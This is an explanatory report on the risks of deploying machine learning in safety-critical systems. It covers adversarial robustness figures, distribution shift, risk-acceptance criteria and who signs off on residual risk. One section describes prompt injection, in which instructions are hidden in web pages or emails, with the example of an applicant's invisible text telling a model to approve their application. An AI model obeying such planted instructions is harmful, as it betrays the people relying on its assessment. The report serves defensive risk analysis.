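# Deploying machine learning in safety-critical settings when its weaknesses cannot be fixed: risk, assurance and liability

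## What machine learning systems cannot yet withstand

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To make a program that recognises pedestrians, developers collect many images, label those that contain pedestrians, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers match the labels. Most current systems use neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple computing units. Carmakers, hospitals, aircraft builders, plant operators and armed forces now put such models into equipment that lives depend on. The models are often very accurate on ordinary inputs, but no known method makes them reliable on inputs that an attacker has chosen or that differ from the examples they learned from. Anyone who deploys one has to plan for these failures.

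### Safety and risk

A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives flight controls, anti-lock brakes, ventilators and reactor shutdown systems as examples. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car approaching a crossing without having detected the child on it. Engineers list the hazards, estimate how often each would lead to harm and how bad the harm would be, and add safeguards. The risk that remains after the safeguards are added is called the residual risk.

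Some risk always remains. The National Academies consider a system safe for a given use once its risk falls below the level society tolerates for that use. That level can differ between a passenger aircraft and the same aircraft in military service. Conventional engineering has met some very demanding levels. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight every day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident.

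Safety engineering depends on engineers being able to write down what each component must do and then check that it does. Nobody knows how to write down, in terms of pixel values, what it means for an image to contain a car, so the training data have to serve as the specification. Those data never cover every possible input, and a model can also learn the wrong pattern from them. The National Academies describe a classifier for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

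### When the world differs from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. The National Academies trace it to three causes.

- **Gaps in coverage.** Every safety-critical system has an operating domain, the stated conditions in which it is allowed to work. If the training data cover part of that domain poorly, performance drops there. A model that has learned stop signs from clear photographs will have trouble with the same signs in harsh conditions.
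- **Simulated data.** Developers often simulate situations that are too rare or too dangerous to record, and the simulation never quite matches the real thing.
- **A changed mix of cases.** Training lowers the overall error rate by favouring common cases at the expense of rare ones. A medical imaging model trained at a university hospital may then go to a hospital that serves mostly military veterans or rural patients, where the formerly rare cases are common.

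The hospital case is awkward because a model's accuracy can fall even when it has seen every type of case before. Suppose a model is right on 98 percent of common cases and 70 percent of rare ones. Its overall accuracy is 96.6 percent where rare cases make up 5 percent of patients, but 86.8 percent where they make up 40 percent. An accuracy figure published for the first setting would be correct there but too high for the second.

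Even inside their operating domain, machine learning systems also encounter things that no training set contained, such as a new type of vehicle on the road or a new disease in a hospital. Software that flags unfamiliar inputs helps, but it misses some of them.

### Inputs that someone has chosen

An adversarial input is an input that someone has altered or placed so that the model gets it wrong. Researchers mostly study a restricted version of the problem, because they can measure it. Take an image x, stored as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with correct class y. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the attacker's task as finding a change δ that meets two conditions:

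argmax p(c | x + δ) ≠ y  and  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The left condition means that the model now gives the highest probability to a wrong class, c. The right condition caps the size of the change at ε. In the most common test, size means the largest change to any single number in the image, and the cap is 8/255, or about 3 percent of the full range. People often cannot see a change that small.

Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every change δ up to a stated size. Nobody can search all the possible changes, so in practice it is the share the model still classifies correctly under the strongest known attacks of that size. This measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, because an untried attack may succeed where the known ones failed. Later attacks can therefore lower the figure for the same model but cannot raise it.

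Defences on RobustBench, the field's public leaderboard, have repeatedly scored lower when testers added or adapted attacks. One defence scored 71.28 percent under the standard set of four attacks and 64.20 percent once testers added attacks borrowed from a related model. Another scored 75.28 percent, which would be the record, but then 73.10 percent under attacks adapted to its design. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives the superseded 75.28 percent as the best result.

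The standard benchmark is CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck. RobustBench gives these results for it, all at the 8/255 cap:

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Current record (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

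The record for accuracy under attack belongs to a model from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. It still ranked first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Out of every 100 test images, the model misclassifies about 6 without an attack, and an attacker can make it misclassify about 20 more. That leaves about 74 percent correct, so the National Academies' remark that the field had not got much beyond 70 percent still holds. On the harder version of the benchmark, which has 100 classes, the best figure on RobustBench is 42.66 percent.

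Making a model robust to attack also lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared 186 defended models with undefended ones and found average losses of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. These averages are approximate because about half of the comparisons use an undefended model of a similar design, where no figure exists for the exact one. The loss matters a good deal in a medical or driving system because it affects every patient and every mile, even when no one is attacking the system.

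The test behind the 73.71 percent figure differs from real attacks in both directions, so the figure should not be read as a forecast for a car or a scanner. The test is harsher than many real situations because it assumes an attacker who knows the model completely, but it is also too mild because real attackers need not respect the 8/255 cap. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages in which the attackers cropped, masked or blurred images and used no optimisation. Defences tuned to one kind of change can also do badly on others. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness when leading models face several kinds of change. The benchmark is best treated as an easy version of the problem, one that remains unsolved after more than ten years of work.

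### Why the problem persists

The defence behind the record is adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly attack the model as it trains and add the altered images, correctly labelled, to its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether scaling this up would be enough by training networks of many sizes on synthetic datasets of varying size and quality, then fitting curves to the results. Their record model had already used 300 million synthetic images. The curves flatten out near 90 percent and project that human-level performance would take around 10³⁰ computing operations, which the researchers equate to about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

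Part of that ceiling comes from the test itself. In a small study by the same researchers, human volunteers also scored only about 90 percent on images altered to fool the record model. In roughly one case in ten, the alteration had changed what the picture looked like, so the original label no longer fitted. A perfect score is therefore unattainable, and the gap left to close is nearer 16 points than 26. That is still a large gap, and closing it through scale alone looks impractical.

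The 2026 paper by Salvatore and colleagues offers a geometric explanation. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so one can treat it as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. For each class the researchers considered the set of all points to which a network gives that class with more than 90 percent confidence. They sampled the set by starting from random noise and nudging the image until the network was confident, and then estimated how many dimensions the samples filled. One of their measures is the participation ratio:

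d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. If the samples vary equally in 50 directions and not at all in the rest, d is 50.

The images that an ordinary undefended network assigns to a class fill about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. Real photographs of a class fill about 10 on the same measure, and about 20 on a second measure based on the distances between neighbouring samples. The paper's headline comparison sets the network's 3,060 on the first measure against the photographs' 20 on the second, where the network's figure is at least 500. The network therefore labels as "cat" an enormous range of images that no person would call a cat, most of which look like static.

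A set that fills nearly every dimension passes close to almost every point in the space. In a simplified case where the set is an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random point to the set falls from about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all 3,072. If real networks behave the same way, any photograph of a dog has a "cat" image close by for an attacker to find.

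Across 18 networks of varying robustness, the classes of more robust networks filled fewer dimensions, as predicted. In the most robust networks they still filled about 250, compared with 10 for real photographs. This is a correlation, and none of the 18 networks was trained to reduce the number of dimensions, so whether doing so deliberately would produce robustness is an open question. The study does give a reason to expect slow progress, because known defences have reduced the number considerably, but it is still far higher than it would need to be if this explanation is right.

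### What a certificate guarantees

A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust, so some researchers try to prove robustness mathematically. Certified robustness is a guarantee that, for a given input, no change up to a stated size will alter the model's answer. Formal verification proves this by analysing the network's arithmetic. Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and takes the most common answer. If that answer leads by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no sufficiently small change to the input will alter it.

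A certificate gives a lower bound on a model's robustness, and an attack gives an upper bound. One provably robust model on RobustBench is certified on 32.24 percent of the test images and still classifies 32.64 percent correctly under attack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But it classifies only 44.73 percent of unaltered images correctly, less than half the rate of an ordinary network.

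The guarantee is narrow in other ways too. It covers only changes up to a certain mathematical size, and a sticker or fog can alter the pixels by far more. It shows that the answer will stay the same, not that it is correct. It also applies only to inputs that someone has checked, while a camera on a moving car delivers new ones many times a second. The National Academies call the classes of attack that formal methods cover "highly restrictive" and add that the methods do not scale to large networks. Vassilev and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about smoothing, which works on classifiers trained on ImageNet but typically certifies only some of the test images. For most safety-critical models, developers have to rely on testing instead.

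### What the standards body concludes

In their survey for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev and colleagues identify three classes of defence against adversarial inputs that have held up: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. All three make models more robust but less accurate, and they require more computation. Most other defences failed under serious attack. One group of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and another defeated thirteen defences by designing an attack for each.

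Some of the limits are theoretical. According to a result the survey cites, reliably detecting an adversarial input is as hard as classifying it correctly, so adding a detector does not make the problem easier. For many tasks, no learning algorithm with proven security exists. The survey concludes that designing mitigations is "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process".

Two of the survey's findings bear directly on vehicles and machinery. Engineers like to combine sensors because a lidar may catch what a camera misses, but the survey reports that redundant information does not by itself make a model with several kinds of input robust. An attack on one input can be enough to defeat it, and researchers have also built attacks on several inputs at once. The survey also finds that the compressed models developers make to fit small on-board computers have the weaknesses of the full-size model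 and some of their own.

NIST's survey advises organisations that rely on models in high-stakes settings to consider measures beyond adversarial testing. It does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use.

### Language models and prompt injection

Large language models, which produce text and increasingly operate other software, have a related weakness. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. For example, if a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, an applicant might add invisible text telling the model to approve theirs.

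David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, explains why prompt injection is hard to fix. In SQL injection, an older attack, a database treats text typed into a web form as a command. Programmers solved this by making the database handle commands and data separately. A language model doesn't separate them, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C, a technical director at the centre, thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be totally mitigated, and wants the people responsible for the risk to treat it as a residual risk that no product can remove. If a system cannot tolerate that risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

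Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, judge that current mitigations do not give full protection, so designers may choose to design their systems assuming that prompt injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted material. AI agents are models that act through other software. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advised organisations to consider lower-risk alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including dropping the task.

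Progress is also harder to measure with language models than with images. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that an attacker on a language model may write anything, so there is no equivalent of the 8/255 cap on pixel changes, and that people still find stronger attacks by hand than automated searches do. Language models therefore have no counterpart to robust accuracy, not even an accepted upper bound. This is a serious gap for anyone considering using one to control physical equipment.

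### What "no known mitigation" leaves open

People who say that these weaknesses have no known mitigation mean something fairly specific. No known technique removes the weakness from the model. Measures around the model can still reduce how often it meets dangerous inputs, catch its errors and limit the harm. A product of four factors makes the difference clear:

risk = exposure × chance of failure × chance that it is not caught × harm

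Exposure is how often the system receives an input that could make it fail. The chance of failure is how often the model gets such an input wrong. The third factor is the chance that no person or other component catches the error in time. Harm is the average damage when an error isn't caught in time. The first three factors together give the frequency of harm, and the last gives its severity. The National Academies' definition of risk combines frequency and severity.

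Suppose a fleet of delivery vehicles meets 1,000 badly obscured signs a year, the model misreads one in ten, and the other safeguards miss one misreading in fifty. That makes two uncaught errors a year. If the operator changes the routes so that the fleet meets only 200 such signs, the figure drops to 0.4. Improving the model until it misread only one sign in fifty would have the same effect, but the operator may not know how to do that. Driving more slowly would make each misreading less likely to injure anyone, though it would not reduce the number of misreadings.

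Two factors in this calculation are easy to get wrong. The first is the chance that the model fails. An attacker does not draw inputs at random, and can reuse an image that works on every vehicle that runs the same model. For deliberate attacks it is therefore prudent to set the chance of failure close to one and look for protection in the other factors. The second is the chance that an error goes uncaught, which must be estimated *given that the model has just failed*. Fog that defeats the main camera may well defeat the backup camera too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards or many units at once. A safeguard that misses one error in fifty in clear weather might miss half of them in fog, which would raise the fleet's uncaught errors from two a year to fifty.

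## Deciding what risk is acceptable and who may accept it

Engineers can estimate how often a hospital's model will miss a tumour or how often a driverless car will hit a cyclist, but they can't decide from that estimate alone whether to deploy the system. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, point out that no activity is free of risk, so the public has to reach some agreement on how much is acceptable. Before a system goes into use, someone has to choose an acceptance criterion, a rule for judging whether the residual risk is low enough. The system also needs a risk owner, the named person or body with authority to accept that risk and answer for it.

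### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to reduce risks to their workers and to other people so far as is reasonably practicable. Engineers usually call this making the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sets out yearly limits that divide risks into three bands.

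| A person's yearly risk of death | Band | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Intolerable | Reduce the risk almost regardless of cost |
| Between the limits | Tolerable if ALARP | Take every reasonably practicable measure |
| Below about 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable | Follow up-to-date good practice |

Most of the analysis concerns risks in the middle band. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, was written for inspectors of major chemical sites. It says that an operator whose risks fall in this band must answer what more they could do and why they have not done it. Cost is a good enough reason only if it is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE put the value of preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. The guidance mentions 10 as a possible upper limit for the ratio of cost to benefit,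 but does not specify how the ratio should rise with the risk.

Suppose a warehouse could fit its robots with an extra sensor that would prevent one death over the life of the fleet. At a ratio of 1, the operator would have to buy it if it cost up to £1.65 million. This threshold would rise to £16.5 million at a ratio of 10, which would apply close to the intolerable limit.

ALARP's main attraction is that a deployer cannot stop improving a system just because it has met a target. The deployer has to add any cheap safeguard that exists, even if the system already outperforms people. HSE also expects established precautions to be in place even when exposure is brief. A machine needs its guard even if it runs for only a few minutes, and by the same reasoning a brief trial of a machine learning system would not excuse missing safeguards.

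ALARP is harder to apply to new technology because HSE starts from authoritative good practice, such as official codes and industry standards, and accepts that new or little-studied hazards may have none. Much of machine learning has none. The numerical limits don't help much either. HSE writes that they "rarely bite", since most British industries do much better than the limits require and public concern often matters more in the decision.

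### Comparisons with existing risks

Many deployers prefer to compare a new system with the one it replaces. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a UK Ministry of Defence policy also known as JSP 936, allows this under the name "globally at least equivalent". If software takes over route planning from people, for example, the risk of failure should be no greater than when people planned the routes. This approach is easy to explain, and the old system's record supplies the target. But it carries over whatever level of harm people tolerated before. Because it compares overall risk, it also allows a new system to be worse in some situations if it is better in others.

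A positive risk balance is slightly stricter, because it requires a net reduction in harm. In 2017 a German government ethics commission made this a condition for licensing automated vehicles, with human driving as the comparison. It fits the usual reason for wanting such vehicles, to save lives, but leaves open how large the reduction should be and who should benefit.

European railway engineers developed a criterion that does not depend on the existing system. It is based on endogenous mortality, the rate of death from internal causes such as disease rather than accidents. This rate is lowest among children of about 5 to 15, at roughly 2 in 10,000 a year by the engineers' figure. They reasoned that a new technology should not add noticeably to this minimum, and assumed that one person might be in contact with 20 technical systems. Dividing 2 in 10,000 by 20 gives a limit of 1 death per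 100,000 people a year for each system.

Minimum endogenous mortality gives every individual the same level of protection, however dangerous the old system was. But the figure of 20 systems is only a convention, and the limit gives odd results for cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) reports more than 37,000 US road deaths in 2016, or roughly 1 in 8,700 of the population. A technology that prevented 90 percent of those deaths would still leave a risk slightly above the limit. US traffic would also exceed HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public, although HSE did not design that limit for roads.

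Carmakers and US law define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Under the international standard that Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cite, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Developers turn this into acceptance criteria, each with a target. The criteria can include things that a count of deaths would miss, such as obeying traffic law or behaving well near cyclists. The definition leaves open which risks are acceptable, so much depends on who writes the criteria. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, a 2025 announcement, acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how a company should show that it is ready.

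### The argument for deploying early

If the aim is to save lives, waiting for a much better system has a cost. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated that cost for automated cars in RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, published by the American research institute in 2017. They compared a policy of allowing the cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. For each year, the core of such a calculation is:

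deaths = miles × [share × automated death rate + (1 − share) × human death rate]

Here "share" is the fraction of all miles that automated cars drive, and the death rates are per mile. The model's inputs include how fast automated cars improve, how quickly people adopt them, whether the cars lead people to travel more, and whether conventional cars also get safer. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and introducing automated cars early saved more lives in the near term in most of them and in the long term in all of them.

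RAND's article describes two of these futures:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars are about 90 percent safer than human drivers by 2035, only five years before equally safe cars go on sale in the late scenario. Most of the difference of 520,000 lives therefore comes from having more automated cars on the road, and little comes from faster learning. The timetable is out of date, since nobody could buy such a car in 2020, but the reasoning about delay does not depend on the dates.

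The argument depends on the cars continuing to improve. RAND says they learn from miles driven. This is plausible for unusual junctions or local driving habits, which a fleet will encounter more often as it grows. It is much less convincing for adversarial inputs, a weakness that more than ten years of research has not removed. The argument also assumes that someone can tell when a car is 10 percent safer than a human driver. Kalra raised this problem herself and said there was no accepted way to measure this.

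Kalra also worried that a crash involving even a fairly safe automated car could provoke a public reaction that halts the industry, which might lead to more deaths than waiting would. She concluded that the right moment lies somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", a more cautious position than the report's title. When the report came out, her spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his companies had influenced the report.

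Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who wrote *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), objects to relying on averages at all. The average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. A good average can also hide a transfer of risk from one group to another, such as from people in cars to pedestrians. And a vehicle with a good overall record may still do things that would count as negligence in a human driver. A court would not excuse a driver for running a red light and hitting someone just because the driver had been careful for the previous ten years.

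A deployer can answer the first of these objections by comparing the system with sober, attentive drivers in modern cars. The other two are harder to answer, because an average does not show who is harmed or how the vehicle behaved, whichever drivers it covers.

### A worked example

Imagine a region of two million people with 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians. Automated vehicles replace all the human-driven ones. Total deaths fall to 80, but pedestrian deaths rise to 30. Among everyone else, deaths fall from 80 to 50. The criteria give quite different answers:

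| Criterion | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ALARP with HSE's limits | Depends | The average resident's risk is 1 in 25,000, below the limit, but the deployer must still show that nothing more is reasonably practicable |
| At least as safe as the existing system | Pass overall, fail for pedestrians | 80 deaths is fewer than 100, but 30 is more than 20 |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | Fail | 1 in 25,000 is four times the limit, though the old traffic was worse at 1 in 20,000 |
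| Positive risk balance | Pass | 20 fewer people die each year |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Depends | The result turns on whether the developer has set a separate target for pedestrians |

The ALARP result can change again depending on whose risk the deployer calculates. HSE assesses the risk to hypothetical people, including the person who faces the most risk. Suppose 120,000 residents get around mainly on foot and account for half of pedestrian deaths. Their yearly risk of dying as pedestrians rises from 10 in 120,000, or 1 in 12,000, to 15 in 120,000, or 1 in 8,000. The new risk is over HSE's limit for the public, even though the average resident is safer than before.

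A deployer who looked only at total deaths would approve this system. It would be better to ask why more pedestrians are dying and whether a change such as lower speeds near crossings would prevent it. If that change saved ten pedestrians a year and caused no other deaths, total deaths would fall to 70 and no group would be worse off than before. Applying ALARP leads directly to this question, whereas checking for a positive risk balance does not. It makes sense to use both, with a separate check on each group that bears the risk.

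### Who signs

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. This definition sets no fixed ceiling, so the choice of authority matters a great deal. The standard is still in use, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) refers to it in a safety supplement issued that May.

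Staff rate each hazard by its severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and by its probability. A matrix combines the two into a risk level of low, medium, serious or high. Pentagon acquisition policy then assigns each level to an official. For a hazard that could kill someone, using the example probabilities in the standard's appendix, the result is:

| Chance of occurring in the life of one item | Risk level | Who may accept it |
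|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or more | High | The service's acquisition executive |
| Between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 1,000 | Serious | The program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs |
| Below 1 in 1 million | Medium | The program manager |

The official has to accept the risk before anyone faces it. For serious and high risks, a representative of the people who will use the equipment must also agree. Each acceptance covers one configuration in stated operating conditions. A retrained model is arguably a new configuration, so it should need a new acceptance.

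Sending larger risks to more senior people helps because a program manager is under pressure to deliver on time, while someone more senior can weigh the risk against other ways of doing the job. But the level of seniority required depends on an estimated probability, and an optimistic estimate leaves the decision with the program manager. If an attacker can fool the model, there may be no sound basis for the estimate.

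The standard partly addresses this problem by having staff assess software on how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has, rather than estimate a failure rate. Software that controls dangerous hardware without any chance of human intervention needs the most thorough checks, including analysis of its code. If the team doesn't complete those checks, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. Engineers can read the code that runs a neural network, but this leaves most of the network's behaviour unchecked, because that behaviour comes from numbers learned in training. On a strict reading, many such systems would therefore need approval at the most senior level.

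British defence has a similar hierarchy for accepting risk. JSP 936 requires risk owners to judge whether the evidence is adequate throughout a system's life. It recommends, but does not require, that designers reduce the opportunities for adversarial attack as far as is reasonably practicable. However, designers must report every remaining known vulnerability to the risk owner. This rule is useful for weaknesses that nobody can fix, because it stops knowledge of them from staying within the engineering team.

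Each use of AI also receives an ethical risk rating, which covers physical harm and issues such as discrimination. The rating is for the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. Minor and moderate risks stay within the part of the ministry that runs the project, major ones go to defence-wide boards, and critical ones go to the second permanent secretary, a top civil servant, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Weapons and other uses of force get special attention. Assuming that the safeguards work could make the ratings too low, since a common-cause failure may defeat both the model and its safeguards.

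Putting the policy into practice is taking time. The UK Ministry of Defence says that JSP 936 is in many ways an "ideal end state" and that many of the supporting tools are still in development. Each major organisation in the ministry now has a senior officer responsible for AI, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. In *AI and Defence*, Whittaker reviewed the handbook that the Defence AI Centre published in 2026 to help staff apply the policy, and found its material on law, ethics and governance still unfinished.

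### How Waymo approves a release

Private companies rarely explain how they make these decisions. Waymo is an exception. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how the company decides whether a particular version of its driving system, on a particular vehicle, is ready for a particular service. Reviewers consider twelve criteria:

| Criterion | What reviewers look at |
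|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and whether the measures against them work |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from any that have not |
| Collision avoidance testing | Performance against a reference model, such as an attentive, unimpaired driver, when other road users create a conflict |
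| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops, slows or gets stranded when it should not |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Performance in foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury |
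| Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have dealt with software bugs, judging each by its worst plausible result |
| Risk management | Whether staff have reviewed and resolved, on time, every risk above "very low" |
| Field safety | Monitoring of the service for new risks, with the power to suspend it |

Some of these criteria concern how well the car drives, and others concern whether staff have done the necessary work. Senior staff consider the results together. Favarò and colleagues do not combine them into one number because they see no reliable way of adding up such different risks. No criterion formally outranks the others, and a single poor result seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

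Three tiers of people are involved in a release decision. Each method of evaluation has an owner, a technical expert who recommends targets and reports on how the new release performed. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The safety board approves the targets and the release, and is accountable for the overall decision. A separate group documents and challenges the process. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI divides responsibilities in a similar way. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Keeping assurance separate helps because people who have spent months on a release may find it hard to see its faults.

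Waymo's board can grant an approval, refuse it, or grant it with conditions. It can exclude difficult situations such as dense fog from the operating domain, or release the software to the fleet in stages. It can also cap total mileage and divide the allowed miles between cities based on how well the company understands each one. These conditions reduce exposure. If the board expects one serious crash per 10 million miles, capping the fleet at 2 million miles lowers the expected number of serious crashes to 0.2 without any change to the model. The cap also limits the damage if the estimated crash rate is too low.

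The paper does not include the targets. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators will need to agree on minimum benchmarks, but should first agree on what to measure. Waymo sets its own targets before each review, using its experts' judgement. An outsider can therefore see what the company examines but not how good a result has to be. Waymo's published crash record gives some indication of how past approvals turned out, but it cannot show what threshold the board applied. In the worked example, Waymo's process would bring the rise in pedestrian deaths to the board's attention, but the public could not tell from the published criteria whether the board had to refuse approval.

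### Those who accept the risk and those who bear it

Risk owners often accept risks that fall mostly on other people, who differ in how much choice they have. Everyone in Waymo's three tiers works for Waymo. In the Pentagon's system, users have a representative, but people who live near a test range do not.

Passengers in a driverless taxi choose to ride and benefit from the trip, although few could judge how safe it is. Patients usually consent to treatment, but they may not know that a model helped to read their scan, and those who arrive unconscious cannot consent. Workers know more about the machines around them and can raise concerns through managers or unions, but they may lose their jobs if they refuse to work beside a robot. HSE's risk limit for workers is ten times its limit for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them in society's wider interest. Bystanders have the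 least choice. Pedestrians can avoid automated cars only by staying at home, and may gain nothing from them.

JSP 936 requires project teams to identify everyone an AI system affects, including civilians and the targets of military action, and to assess the effects on each group. Other deployers could do the same by listing who gains, who bears the risk, who agreed to it and who can stop it. If a group bears the risk but gains nothing, did not agree to it and cannot stop it, the deployer should be slow to accept that risk on the group's behalf.

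### Imposing risk without consent

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to adding up risks and benefits without regard to who receives them. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he starts from the principle that each person has a right not to be put at risk by others. Without exceptions, this right would forbid almost everything, including driving to work. Hansson therefore allows an exception when the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed to it.

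This gives a usable test for the invented region. The average resident passes easily because their yearly risk of death falls from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 25,000, but a resident who walks everywhere fails because their risk rises by half. Some of the people who fail might gain in other ways, such as a blind resident who can travel alone for the first time. For the rest, the deployer would have to reduce the risk or offer something in return. Compensation after an accident may make the arrangement less unfair, but it can't benefit a person who has died.

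All traffic and all medicine impose risks, so it is unreasonable to demand that every affected person consent. If each pedestrian had a veto, no vehicle could use the road. But the way a risk is distributed may still be unfair. Drivers put one another at risk and all get to use the roads, so the arrangement is roughly mutual. In medicine, the patient who takes the risk of a treatment is usually the one who hopes to benefit from it. A company that runs a fleet, however, receives the fares while other people bear the physical danger.

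A stronger reply is that refusing to deploy also leads to deaths. In the example, automated vehicles save 30 people outside the pedestrian group each year, while 10 more pedestrians die. Someone who counts every life equally will want to deploy, but someone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one may not, and the example cannot show which view is right. A deployer can often avoid the choice by changing the vehicles' speed, routes or hours of operation. It seems reasonable to expect such changes first, and to accept a higher risk for one group only if the deployer can show that no practicable change would remove it. An elected government or a regulator should then decide whether to accept that risk, because the deployer has an interest in the answer.

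### When not to deploy

HSE considers banning an activity when the risk is so high and so hard to control that nobody can be confident of any available measure. Its examples include 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, and certain lead glazes that once poisoned pottery workers. It also considers a ban when society, through its democratic institutions, does not accept the risk, even if experts regard the controls as adequate. HSE says that both situations are rare, partly because technology can now control most risks. The weaknesses of machine learning are an exception, at least for now.

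JSP 936 adds inadequate evidence as a reason not to adopt AI, and this applies especially to machine learning. A team may be unable to state precisely what the system should do, trace its behaviour back to those requirements, or predict what it will do in a particular case. The policy accepts that some applications can tolerate this uncertainty, but the ministry must not adopt AI where the resulting risk is too great. Teams must also compare AI with existing technology. If a pressure switch or an ordinary computer program does the job well enough, a model with weaknesses that cannot be fixed is difficult to justify.

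Deliberate attack can make the decision quite clear. Suppose a chemical plant wants a camera-based model to decide when to shut down a reactor, and a missed shutdown could kill 50 people. For a single major industrial site, HSE regards an accident of that size as intolerable if it is likely more than once in 5,000 years. The plant's analysts expect one serious attack every 100 years and assume that the attacker will succeed in fooling the model. The other safeguards can then miss no more than one attack in 50:

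1/100 × 1 × 1/50 = 1/5,000

Even a backup that caught 49 attacks out of 50 would only bring the risk down to the limit of what HSE regards as intolerable, and the operator would still have to take every further reasonably practicable measure. If the only backup uses the same camera as the model, the operator has no grounds for claiming that it would catch that many. The operator should leave the model out of the shutdown decision until the plant has a safeguard that works without the camera.

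## Limiting what the model decides and building a fallback

A chemical plant that keeps a camera-based model out of its shutdown decision can still use the model for other work, such as alerting an operator to a leaking pipe. The model will make as many mistakes as before, but fewer of them will hurt anyone. Giving the model a smaller role is often the cheapest safeguard. The system also needs a fallback, which is what it does when the model cannot be trusted.

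### How close the model is to the safety function

Functional safety is the part of engineering that covers equipment that must act correctly to prevent harm, such as a valve that closes when the pressure gets too high. Engineers call the valve's task a safety function. The main standards in the field, including the IEC 61508 series, are written for hardware and conventional software, and some functional safety standards forbid AI.

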